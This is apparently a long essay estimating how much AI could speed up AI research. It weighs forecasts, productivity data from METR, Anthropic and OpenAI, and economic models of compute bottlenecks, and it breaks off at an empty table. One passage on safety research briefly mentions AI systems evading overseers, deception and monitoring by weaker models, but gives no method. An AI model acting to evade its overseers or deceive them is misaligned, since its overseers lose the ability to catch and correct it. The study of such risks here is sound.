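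One reason is that people working in parallel get in each other's way. They repeat each other's experiments, and they wait for results that their own work depends on. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the economists' name for this, the "stepping on toes" effect. A simple way to represent this duplication penalty is to raise the number of researchers to a power λ between 0 and 1:

pace of research = serial speed × (number of researchers)^λ

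If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the pace of research. The 100,000 copies outnumber the human team 100 to 1, so their numbers make research √100 = 10 times faster. Their speed multiplies this by another 10, making research 100 times faster overall. In six months they would get as far as the human team would in 50 years, if nothing else slowed them down.

Increasing serial speed avoids the penalty because it adds no colleagues. When a team grows tenfold, each member has ten times as many people to keep up with and is more likely to duplicate somebody's work. A team that stays the same size and works ten times faster has the same discussions and makes the same false starts in a tenth of the time. Only processes outside the team, such as an experiment that takes a week to run, take as long as before.

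The choice of 0.5 is illustrative. With a λ of 0.3, the company's research would go about 40 times faster, and with 0.8 about 400 times. Davidson pointed out that there are few historical cases in which a field suddenly received a huge amount of intellectual labor while its other inputs stayed the same. Applying any exponent that economists measure among human researchers to a hundredfold increase therefore requires a lot of extrapolation.

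The speed-up also depends on the size of the human team. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), Davidson says perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers are behind the biggest innovations in AI. If the right comparison is with 50 such people, and the copies are as good, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 450.

#### Trading copies for speed

Companies can, to some extent, run fewer copies of a model at higher speed. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a company could replace *k*³ copies of a model with a single copy running *k*² times faster. This would cut total research labor by a factor of *k*. But by the formula above, it would multiply the pace of research by *k*^(2 − 3λ), which is greater than 1 whenever λ is below two-thirds. With λ at 0.5 and *k* at 5, the company would lose four-fifths of its research labor but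 do research 2.2 times faster.

Aschenbrenner uses this rule to turn his 100 million researchers into about 1 million working at 100 times human speed, but he seems to count some of the speed twice. He assumes the copies already run at 5 times human speed, so 100 million researcher-equivalents would be only 20 million copies. Applying the rule to those would leave about 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, which is close to the workforces in *AI 2027*.

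The first automated researchers may also have little speed advantage over people if they need very long chains of reasoning. Greenblatt noted that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, sometimes took longer than a person would. He guessed that engineers could fix most of this slowness once they tried.

#### Blind spots that copies share

The penalty could be smaller for AI than for people. Aschenbrenner argues that a company would need to train only one automated researcher, which it could then copy. He adds that the copies could share everything they had learned and would have no office politics. This should reduce the waiting and much of the repetition.

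But copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Among 100,000 people with different educations and hunches, some are likely to notice what others miss. Greenblatt gave the example of a man who has to cross a river with a goat, in a boat that holds both of them. The answer is one trip, but AI models of the time often gave a complicated answer because the question resembles a famous puzzle with an extra passenger. Asking a thousand copies would not have helped much if nearly all of them confused the two puzzles.

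Asking a model the same question 64 times and taking the most common answer improves accuracy only modestly. If the errors were independent, a model that is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question would be right more than 90% of the time by majority vote. The small gain suggests that the errors are mostly shared across attempts.

A company could reduce the problem by giving copies different instructions and information, or by using models from several developers. According to Greenblatt, models could get the river question right if someone told them it was a trick, but that only works when a person already suspects a mistake. In safety research, the worst blind spots may be ones nobody suspects, so a very large workforce could spend a crunch period pursuing the same wrong idea.

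### When automated researchers might arrive

Cotra's definition of crunch time requires automated researchers. But if AI becomes dangerous before it can replace human researchers, for example because it is very good at hacking, people could face the same dangers with far less research labor than the table suggests.

OpenAI has one of the earliest dates for an automated AI researcher. In *Research acceleration*, it set a target of March 2028 for this next step after the intern. The date is a company's goal for its own work, and it doesn't come with a number of such researchers that OpenAI could afford to run. In 2024, Aschenbrenner gave a similar schedule for the case where the last parts of the job prove hard to automate. He expected AI to speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, to automate more than 90% of research a year later, and to speed it up by 10 times or more in 2028 or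 2029.

When they published *AI 2027*, its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, but their median estimates were later, and Lifland's was 2030. In July 2025 they revised their model, which moved its median a year and a half later. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), a co-author describes the scenario as about 80th percentile for speed.

In February 2025, Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that AI would be able to largely automate an AI company within four years and a 50% chance within eight, which puts his median at early 2033. He was estimating when the ability would exist, and companies might take longer to use it.

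The slowest of these forecasts comes from a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, said 2047.

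The panel was answering a harder question than the others, though. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could automate AI research long before it met that standard in law or management. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. So the panel's dates are weak evidence that automated AI researchers are decades away, although they show that many informed people doubt AI will soon master every kind of intellectual work.

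If AI that can do research arrives later, its workforce could be larger on the first day. If the computing power for running models kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, companies would have about 100 times as much of it in 2033 as in 2028. Greenblatt doubts that this growth rate can last long past about 2030, because AI chips will by then take up most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity, and further growth will require new factories.

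## How much does AI speed up AI research today?

Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, on the best available estimate, and AI probably caused most of the increase. The estimate comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and published its findings on November 5. Other figures from Anthropic are much larger. Its engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024, and staff using its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

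These figures can all be accurate because they measure different things. None of them is a progress multiplier. Nobody can observe that directly at a company whose staff use AI all day, because nobody knows how fast they would work without it. Researchers instead measure how much work AI systems do, how quickly people finish tasks, how productive staff think they are and how fast new models improve. Of these, the rate of model improvement is the closest to a progress multiplier, and the amount of work AI systems do is the furthest from it.

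### Agents, code and experiments

OpenAI measures activity partly by how long its AI agents run. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and correcting the errors. *Research acceleration* (2026), the post that announced OpenAI's automated research intern, reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization by mid-August. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff worked.

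An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. A researcher who keeps four agents busy for a little over six hours each uses about 25 agent-hours, or 3.1 agent-workdays. This figure measures time, not output, though Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound like three extra researchers for every human one. It could overstate the labor done, since eight hours on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent fixing a serious bug, or understate it, since an agent that does two days' work in two hours counts as only a quarter of a workday.

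The agents also need supervision. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether they succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam drew a more skeptical conclusion from OpenAI's data, which was that the agents have hardly improved at finishing real research tasks without help. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam thinks AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. His view is compatible with OpenAI's account, since an agent that succeeds after two corrections can still save a lot of time. But the large workforces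 that forecasters describe would have to work mostly unassisted. If every eight-hour task took 20 minutes of a person's attention, one person could supervise at most 24 agents.

OpenAI's count of experiments measures research more directly. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over that time, so researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the agents write. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures.

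Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines regardless of quality. The extra code has made human review a bottleneck.

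To estimate roughly what eight times as much code would mean for research, suppose a researcher used to spend half the week writing code, and every finding takes a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding took no time, the researcher could spend the whole week on the other work, which would double both findings and code. Code could grow eightfold only if coding had once taken up at least seven-eighths of the week. So either researchers used to do little except write code, or they now write much more of it for each finding.

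Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models of this trade-off. In all of them, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A reader of Kwa's note also objected that easier coding lets people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. If most of the added code is for ideas that fail, the gain in research could be much smaller.

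Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν* (2026) reported the 26% alongside a call by senior AI researchers for companies to disclose how far they have automated their own research. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which could inflate the figure if the models overrate work like their own.

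Even an accurate figure for Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure the speed-up. If Claude took over 26% of the work completely and people spent the time they saved on the rest, research would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times faster. A comment on Redwood Research's blog points out that AI also changes what work a company does, so Claude may be leading some work that nobody would have bothered to do before.

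### METR's trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of how AI affects the time programmers take to finish a task. The tools it tested are long out of date, but the trial still shows how badly people can judge their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints its abstract. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, each small enough to finish in an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

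The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would save nearly 40% of the time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. The point estimates mean developers worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI.

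METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

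A few such tasks can make a large difference to the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on them. Two more tasks take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. AI reduces the total for all ten tasks from 80 hours to 40, a twofold speed-up. If the developer holds back the two long tasks from the trial, the measured speed-up will be only about 1.1.

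METR thinks the developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much faster. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and then could not say how long the first task had taken. The trials cannot show how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic or OpenAI, because coding is only part of AI research and the developers were not working at an AI company.

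Anthropic avoids the problem of task choice by giving each new model the same job, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it doesn't measure how much faster real training would be.

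Anthropic also tested AI agents on a safety research question, roughly whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the results of weak supervision and those of training on correct answers. Claude-powered agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the two people each worked 40 hours, the agents used ten times as many hours and got about four times as far. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

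### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic has asked its staff several times how much AI helps them. In one survey, they reported being 1.5 times as productive with AI. Later, in March 2026, the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Staff who used the best internal model in October put the gain at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

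METR regards the October answers as very weak evidence. Two of its reasons, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), are that staff answered informal Slack polls without much thought and that a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in May, when it reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic itself thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than 4.

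People may also be answering the wrong question. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR tried to separate speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) from value (how much more useful the person's work has become). METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project.

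The median respondent reported being 3 times as fast with AI. The median gains in value were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question, and even those may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people whose answers implied at least a tenfold gain in value by more than one measure. It could see the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random.

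In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not otherwise have made them, so counting them as four years of progress would greatly overstate how much they advanced its research.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

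METR's November report skips these steps and measures how fast Anthropic's models improve. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It gave a wider range, from 1.3 to 3, because the index could be misleading in ways the confidence interval doesn't cover.

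A faster pace doesn't prove that AI is the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models such as o1, a new kind of AI. Human researchers could have produced the same acceleration with these models. But reasoning models arrived in late 2024, so they had already contributed to much of the earlier progress that METR used for comparison. Another new method could have had a similar effect since then.

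METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mostly as an assistant and less through agents working entirely on their own, although there were signs that this would soon change.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

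METR had some independence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free use of their models. METR also criticized its host, finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

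Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In September, it concluded in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace. It put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay on METR's report. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7. METR arrived at 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

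The choice of models matters because there are so few. Anthropic fitted one of its earlier trend lines to just eight models. Mythos Preview scored almost six points above that line, while Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterward, scored close to it. One exceptionally good model can raise the average pace for a year without any lasting change. That is less likely to explain the faster pace here, because it continued in the unreleased models after Mythos Preview.

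Two other problems could make the estimate too high. The index consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may have improved less at other kinds of work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

### Eight times the code at twice the pace

The table lists the main figures, starting with those furthest from a progress multiplier.

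| What it measures | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 3.1 workdays per human workday, August 2026 | OpenAI, about itself |
| Code written by Claude | Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level, spring 2026 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Research led by Claude | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as judges |
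| Time per coding task | 19% longer with AI, early 2025 | METR, in a randomized trial |
| Time per coding task | 4% to 18% shorter with AI, from August 2025 | METR, in a trial weakened by selection |
| Speed of one's own work | 3 times, early 2026 | Technical workers, in METR's survey |
| Value of one's own work | 1.4 to 2 times, early 2026 | Technical workers, in METR's survey |
| Output of Anthropic staff | 4 times in March 2026, 12 times in October | The staff themselves |
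| Growth of Anthropic's test scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate, October 2026 | METR, from Anthropic's data |

A made-up project shows how the large and small figures can be consistent. Suppose it used to take 100 hours, including 40 spent writing code. Now that code takes little effort to write, the team writes four times as much of it for the same project, including extra tests, tools and ideas that fail. AI does most of the writing, so this takes 10 hours. AI also reduces the other 60 hours to 40. The project now takes 50 hours, so research goes twice as fast. Since the team finishes twice as many projects and writes four times as much code for each, it produces eight times as much code.

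This team could also honestly report a gain of more than 4 times. Without AI, all the code they now write would take 160 hours and the other work 60, for a total of 220 hours. With AI, they do it in 50, which is 4.4 times as fast. But without AI they would not have written most of that code, and the project would have taken 100 hours.

The Opus 5.5 system card and METR's report can also both be right. If AI caused 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, it added 0.72, which brings the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. By that calculation, AI alone had not yet doubled the pace in October.

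The figure of 1.7 is still not a progress multiplier, for two reasons. Staff already used some AI during the earlier period, so METR was not comparing today's pace with human labor alone. Test scores also improve partly because of more training compute, which research labor doesn't directly speed up. If compute and better methods each produced half of the earlier progress, and AI added 0.72 to the methods half, that half grew from 0.5 to 1.22, about 2.4 times its earlier size. If AI had already sped up work on methods by 10% in the earlier period, the multiplier for methods would be about 2.7.

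Those shares are guesses, and METR's own range is wide, but a multiplier of around 2 or 3 for better methods would fit the available evidence. *AI 2027* has a multiplier of 4 in March 2027. According to the essay on METR's report, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the pace has surprised at least one of the more careful forecasters. Naam calculates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for the acceleration to sustain itself.

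### What a sound measurement would need

The most direct test would compare research teams with and without AI for several months, with equal computing power and similar projects. METR has considered assigning AI to whole developers instead of single tasks, so that developers couldn't keep the tasks AI does best out of the study. People who hate working without AI might still refuse to join. The test would also slow research at a leading company. If AI doubles the pace, a team that works without it for three months loses a month and a half of progress. Because teams share code and results, a team without AI would still benefit from what its colleagues did with AI.

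The test would also have to measure progress rather than output. It could track how much less computing power a company needs each year to train a model to a fixed level of ability. That would separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs. The tests of ability should include work that is hard to grade, and outside researchers would need to see the results for unreleased models and be free to publish them.

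Surveys are cheaper and could be improved. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains with less bias than the staff who use the tools.

None of this would measure safety research, which matters most for what people could achieve in crunch time. Anthropic can see its capability research speed up in its test scores, but no comparable index tracks how well people can control AI systems or tell whether to trust them. Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors is one of the few direct comparisons between people and AI in safety research, but its agents worked toward a score that people had defined, and much of safety research has no such score.

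## Do compute and the remaining human tasks cap the speed-up?

Automated researchers who do 100 times as much effective thinking as a company's human staff would still have to share the company's chips for their experiments, and no company can multiply its chips by 100 in a few months. People may also have to keep doing some of the research. Either limit could keep the speed-up far smaller than the increase in labor. Economists have a standard formula for estimating how much smaller, but the result depends mostly on one number that nobody has measured well.

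### The formula and its ceiling

Let *L* stand for research labor and *K* for experimental compute, the computing power that runs experiments rather than the automated researchers themselves. A production function is a formula for how inputs combine into output, and a common one is

*Y* = [*aL*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*K*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is the pace of research, and *a* is the weight on labor, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimizing the cost of the same research will raise its compute per researcher by σ percent. Economists call this function a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because σ stays the same however large either input becomes.

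Labor runs into a ceiling when σ is below 1. Then ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ gets smaller as labor grows and approaches zero. In the limit, only the compute term remains:

highest pace = [(1 − *a*)*K*^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ) × *K*

Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, so the starting pace is also 1. If σ is 0.7, then ρ is about −0.43 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5. Even with unlimited automated researchers, a company's research would go at most about five times as fast until it got more compute.

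The table shows the pace for several values of σ, with equal weights and compute fixed at 1. After the duplication penalty, the company with 100,000 automated researchers had a hundredfold increase in labor.

| σ | ρ | Pace with 100 times the labor | Pace with 10,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
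| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | None |

When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to *L*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*). With equal weights, 100 times the labor multiplies the pace by √100 = 10. The pace has no ceiling, but each doubling takes four times the labor.

*AI 2027* forecasts that 900 times the labor would make research 25 times as fast. For that much labor, the formula gives a 30-fold speed-up if σ is 1 but only a 10-fold speed-up if σ is 0.83, so the forecast corresponds to a σ close to 1.

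The ceiling depends on the weights as well. At σ = 0.7, it falls from 5 to 2.6 if compute counts for two-thirds and labor for one-third, and rises to 13 if those weights are reversed. It also rises in proportion to experimental compute, *K*. If *K* grew 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as the computing power for running models, a ceiling of 5 would become 12.5 by the end of a 12-month window.

### Two answers from the same four companies

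The cleanest way to measure σ would be to give similar research teams different amounts of compute and see how much each discovers. No such trial was available, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) infers σ from what companies bought. Its data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

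Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose. If compute were a poor substitute for labor, they would have bought only a little more and kept most of the savings. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is accordingly 2.58, which means that companies buy about six times as much compute per employee when its price halves relative to wages. With that value, compute would not cap research.

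Their other estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. Models grew enormously over the same decade, and a method that improves a small model may fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each company's research compute by the compute it used to train its models, to get the number of experiments it could run at the scale of its best models. If chips become 10 times cheaper while training runs grow 1,000-fold, an experiment at that scale costs 100 times more. A company that buys far more compute under these conditions may just be paying more for experiments it cannot do without.

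On this reading, the estimate of σ is −0.10. Theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more labor achieves nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether research needs experiments near the size of the largest models. If researchers could predict how a method will work in a large model from a test that uses a thousandth of the compute, they could run 1,000 tests with the compute of one frontier-scale run. But this gain is fixed, so the number of experiments would still stop growing when compute did. Automated researchers would remove this limit only if they kept getting better at learning from small experiments.

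Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they concede that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. Their staff counts include people in operations and sales, and many of their wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

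The higher estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and so implies a ceiling, though a distant one of about 325 with equal weights. The frontier-scale version has some support, because allowing for the size of training runs changed the estimate greatly, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

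Whether AI progress can keep speeding up without more people or chips depends heavily on σ. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, this can happen only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. They think that is unlikely, because human researchers could then have started the same acceleration by themselves.

### The argument from manufacturing

Before these estimates existed, researchers at Epoch AI used a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch argued that a σ this low would end a software-only acceleration after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. It admitted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, but it saw no reason to assume that AI differed from other industries, where inputs often limit one another.

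In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson answered the argument, first calculating that it implies a ceiling of 6 on the speed-up (he rounds ρ to −0.4; without rounding, the ceiling is 5). Other estimates from the wider economy give ceilings from about 2 to about 100. At the low end, a company that suddenly acquired trillions of superintelligent researchers would only double its pace.

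Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, and he doubts ceilings below 30. He asked AI researchers what they could do with unlimited intellectual labor. They could use it to develop better ideas, design better experiments, stop failing runs early, make every part of the software more efficient, and run more of their tests on small models. A washing machine manufacturer would gain little from most of this, and it couldn't learn much from building miniature machines. So σ could easily be higher in AI research than in manufacturing.

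This is an appeal to intuition, and Davidson grants that a skeptic can accept a low ceiling. A survey gives him some support. It asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would go if every employee were as good as the company's best, and the median guess was a factor of 6. If that is right, more capable employees alone would push the speed-up past the ceiling of 5 inferred from manufacturing. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and researchers have overestimated their own gains from AI before.

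His statistical objection is stronger. The factories in such studies typically differ by a factor of about two in labor per unit of capital. Crunch time would raise that ratio a hundredfold or more, far outside the range of the data. The studies also compare factories with more or fewer workers, while automated researchers might be faster and cleverer as well as more numerous. These are good reasons to distrust 0.7, but they don't show that the true number is higher.

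Davidson also argues that the skeptics hold compute constant when what matters is the number of experiments, which can grow because better software reduces the compute each one needs. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Labor and experiments would then grow together. An earlier Epoch AI post, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, had raised a doubt about this, pointing out that software progress elsewhere may do little to reduce the compute that experiments require. If experiments have to match the largest models in scale, efficiency doesn't help, because companies use the compute they save to train larger models.

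Davidson answers this with historical evidence. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero, because progress should then have slowed as those experiments became scarcer. A σ of 0.7 fits better, because the number of researchers grew over the same period, and more labor still helps below the ceiling.

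However, the history of hardware gives the skeptics some support. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates. Perhaps better chips let researchers try more complex ideas, some of which made software more efficient. If so, software progress would slow once chips stopped improving. We can't tell from the historical record, because computing power has never stayed constant while research labor multiplied.

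The limit may also weaken over time. Economists tend to find higher values of σ over long periods than over short ones. Davidson borrows an explanation from the economist Charles Jones, who suggested that new workers at first have to use the existing equipment, and that producers later invent methods that suit the new mix. This can take decades in manufacturing, but Davidson thinks automated researchers might reorganize AI research in days or weeks. They would also need only one good method that doesn't use too much compute, such as extrapolating from small tests or building better tools around existing models, though the dispute is over whether such a method exists.

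Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, which means a σ between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10% to 40% chance of an extreme acceleration, in which software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. In a METR research note (2026), Whitfill and a co-author examine possible bottlenecks in data, training compute and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

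The dispute over σ matters less for planning crunch time than for predicting an explosion. With 100 times the labor and equal weights, research would move 3.7 times as fast under Epoch's σ and 6 to 10 times as fast under Davidson's range. A 12-month window would then hold about four years of research at the old pace under Epoch's σ, or six to ten years under Davidson's range. The choice of σ would matter much more with 100,000 times the labor, when research would move 5 times as fast under Epoch's σ and 20 to 316 times as fast under Davidson's range.

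### How much compute safety research needs

These estimates all concern research that makes AI more capable, and safety research may depend on compute more or less heavily. Some safety research is mostly thinking and writing and takes almost no compute, such as working out how an AI system might evade its overseers, looking for gaps in the argument that a system is safe, or developing theories of how training shapes a model's goals. Other work needs only enough compute to run an existing model. Researchers can test it for deception, read records of its behavior, try to trick it into breaking its rules, or use a weaker model to monitor it. They can also study the internal workings of small models with little compute.

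Compute becomes a serious limit when researchers need to know how training affects the largest models. A method that keeps a small model honest may fail on a model capable enough to recognize a test. To find out, a company may have to train one frontier model with the method and another without it, and perhaps repeat both runs because results vary by chance. Deliberately training models to misbehave, so that researchers can practice catching them, takes just as much compute if those models have to be as capable as the real ones. Studying how a frontier model represents its knowledge and goals can also take a lot of compute.

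The weight *a* represents this difference. With σ = 0.7, 100 times the labor and no additional compute, research goes 32 times faster if labor has a weight of 0.9, as it might in mostly conceptual work. If labor has a weight of 0.1, as it might in work that consists mainly of large training runs, research goes only 1.2 times faster. A company could make rapid progress on theories of safe training with automated researchers and still lack the compute to test them on the large models they are meant for.

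Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors shows how compute could cap the speed-up. Its agents quickly found a method in small experiments, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The remaining work may be mostly large experiments, which need more compute.

If safety research gets only a small share of a company's compute, the company can increase that share tenfold in a day. Research on AI capabilities lacks this way around the limit, because a company can't increase its total compute tenfold in a few months. With equal weights and σ = 0.7, 100 times the labor speeds up safety research 3.7 times. With ten times the compute as well, the speed-up is 24 times. A plan to assign automated researchers to safety therefore also needs to reserve chips for their experiments.

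### Tasks that only humans can do

If people still had to do part of the research, their work would limit the speed-up, as would compute. Tadepalli (2026) models this case in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects to the usual practice of adding all research labor into one total, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, a million copies of an AI system that can't do some essential task may not be able to replace one person who can.

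Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and *L* human researchers do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so extra work on one only partly makes up for neglecting another. Here σ measures substitution between tasks, not between labor and experimental compute.

The ceiling follows from supposing that AI labor is unlimited. The automated tasks then hold nothing up, and all the people move to the remaining share, 1 − α. Each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − α) of human labor, compared with *L* when people were spread over everything. Combining the tasks with the same kind of formula as before gives

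most research possible = [(1 − α) × (*L*/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = *L*(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If σ is zero, this becomes *L*/(1 − α), which is the limit in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, which makes the ceilings much higher. The last column of the table gives the amount of research when AI labor is 100 times human labor instead of unlimited. All figures are multiples of the research the people would do without AI, before any duplication penalty.

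| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 | With 100 times the labor at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
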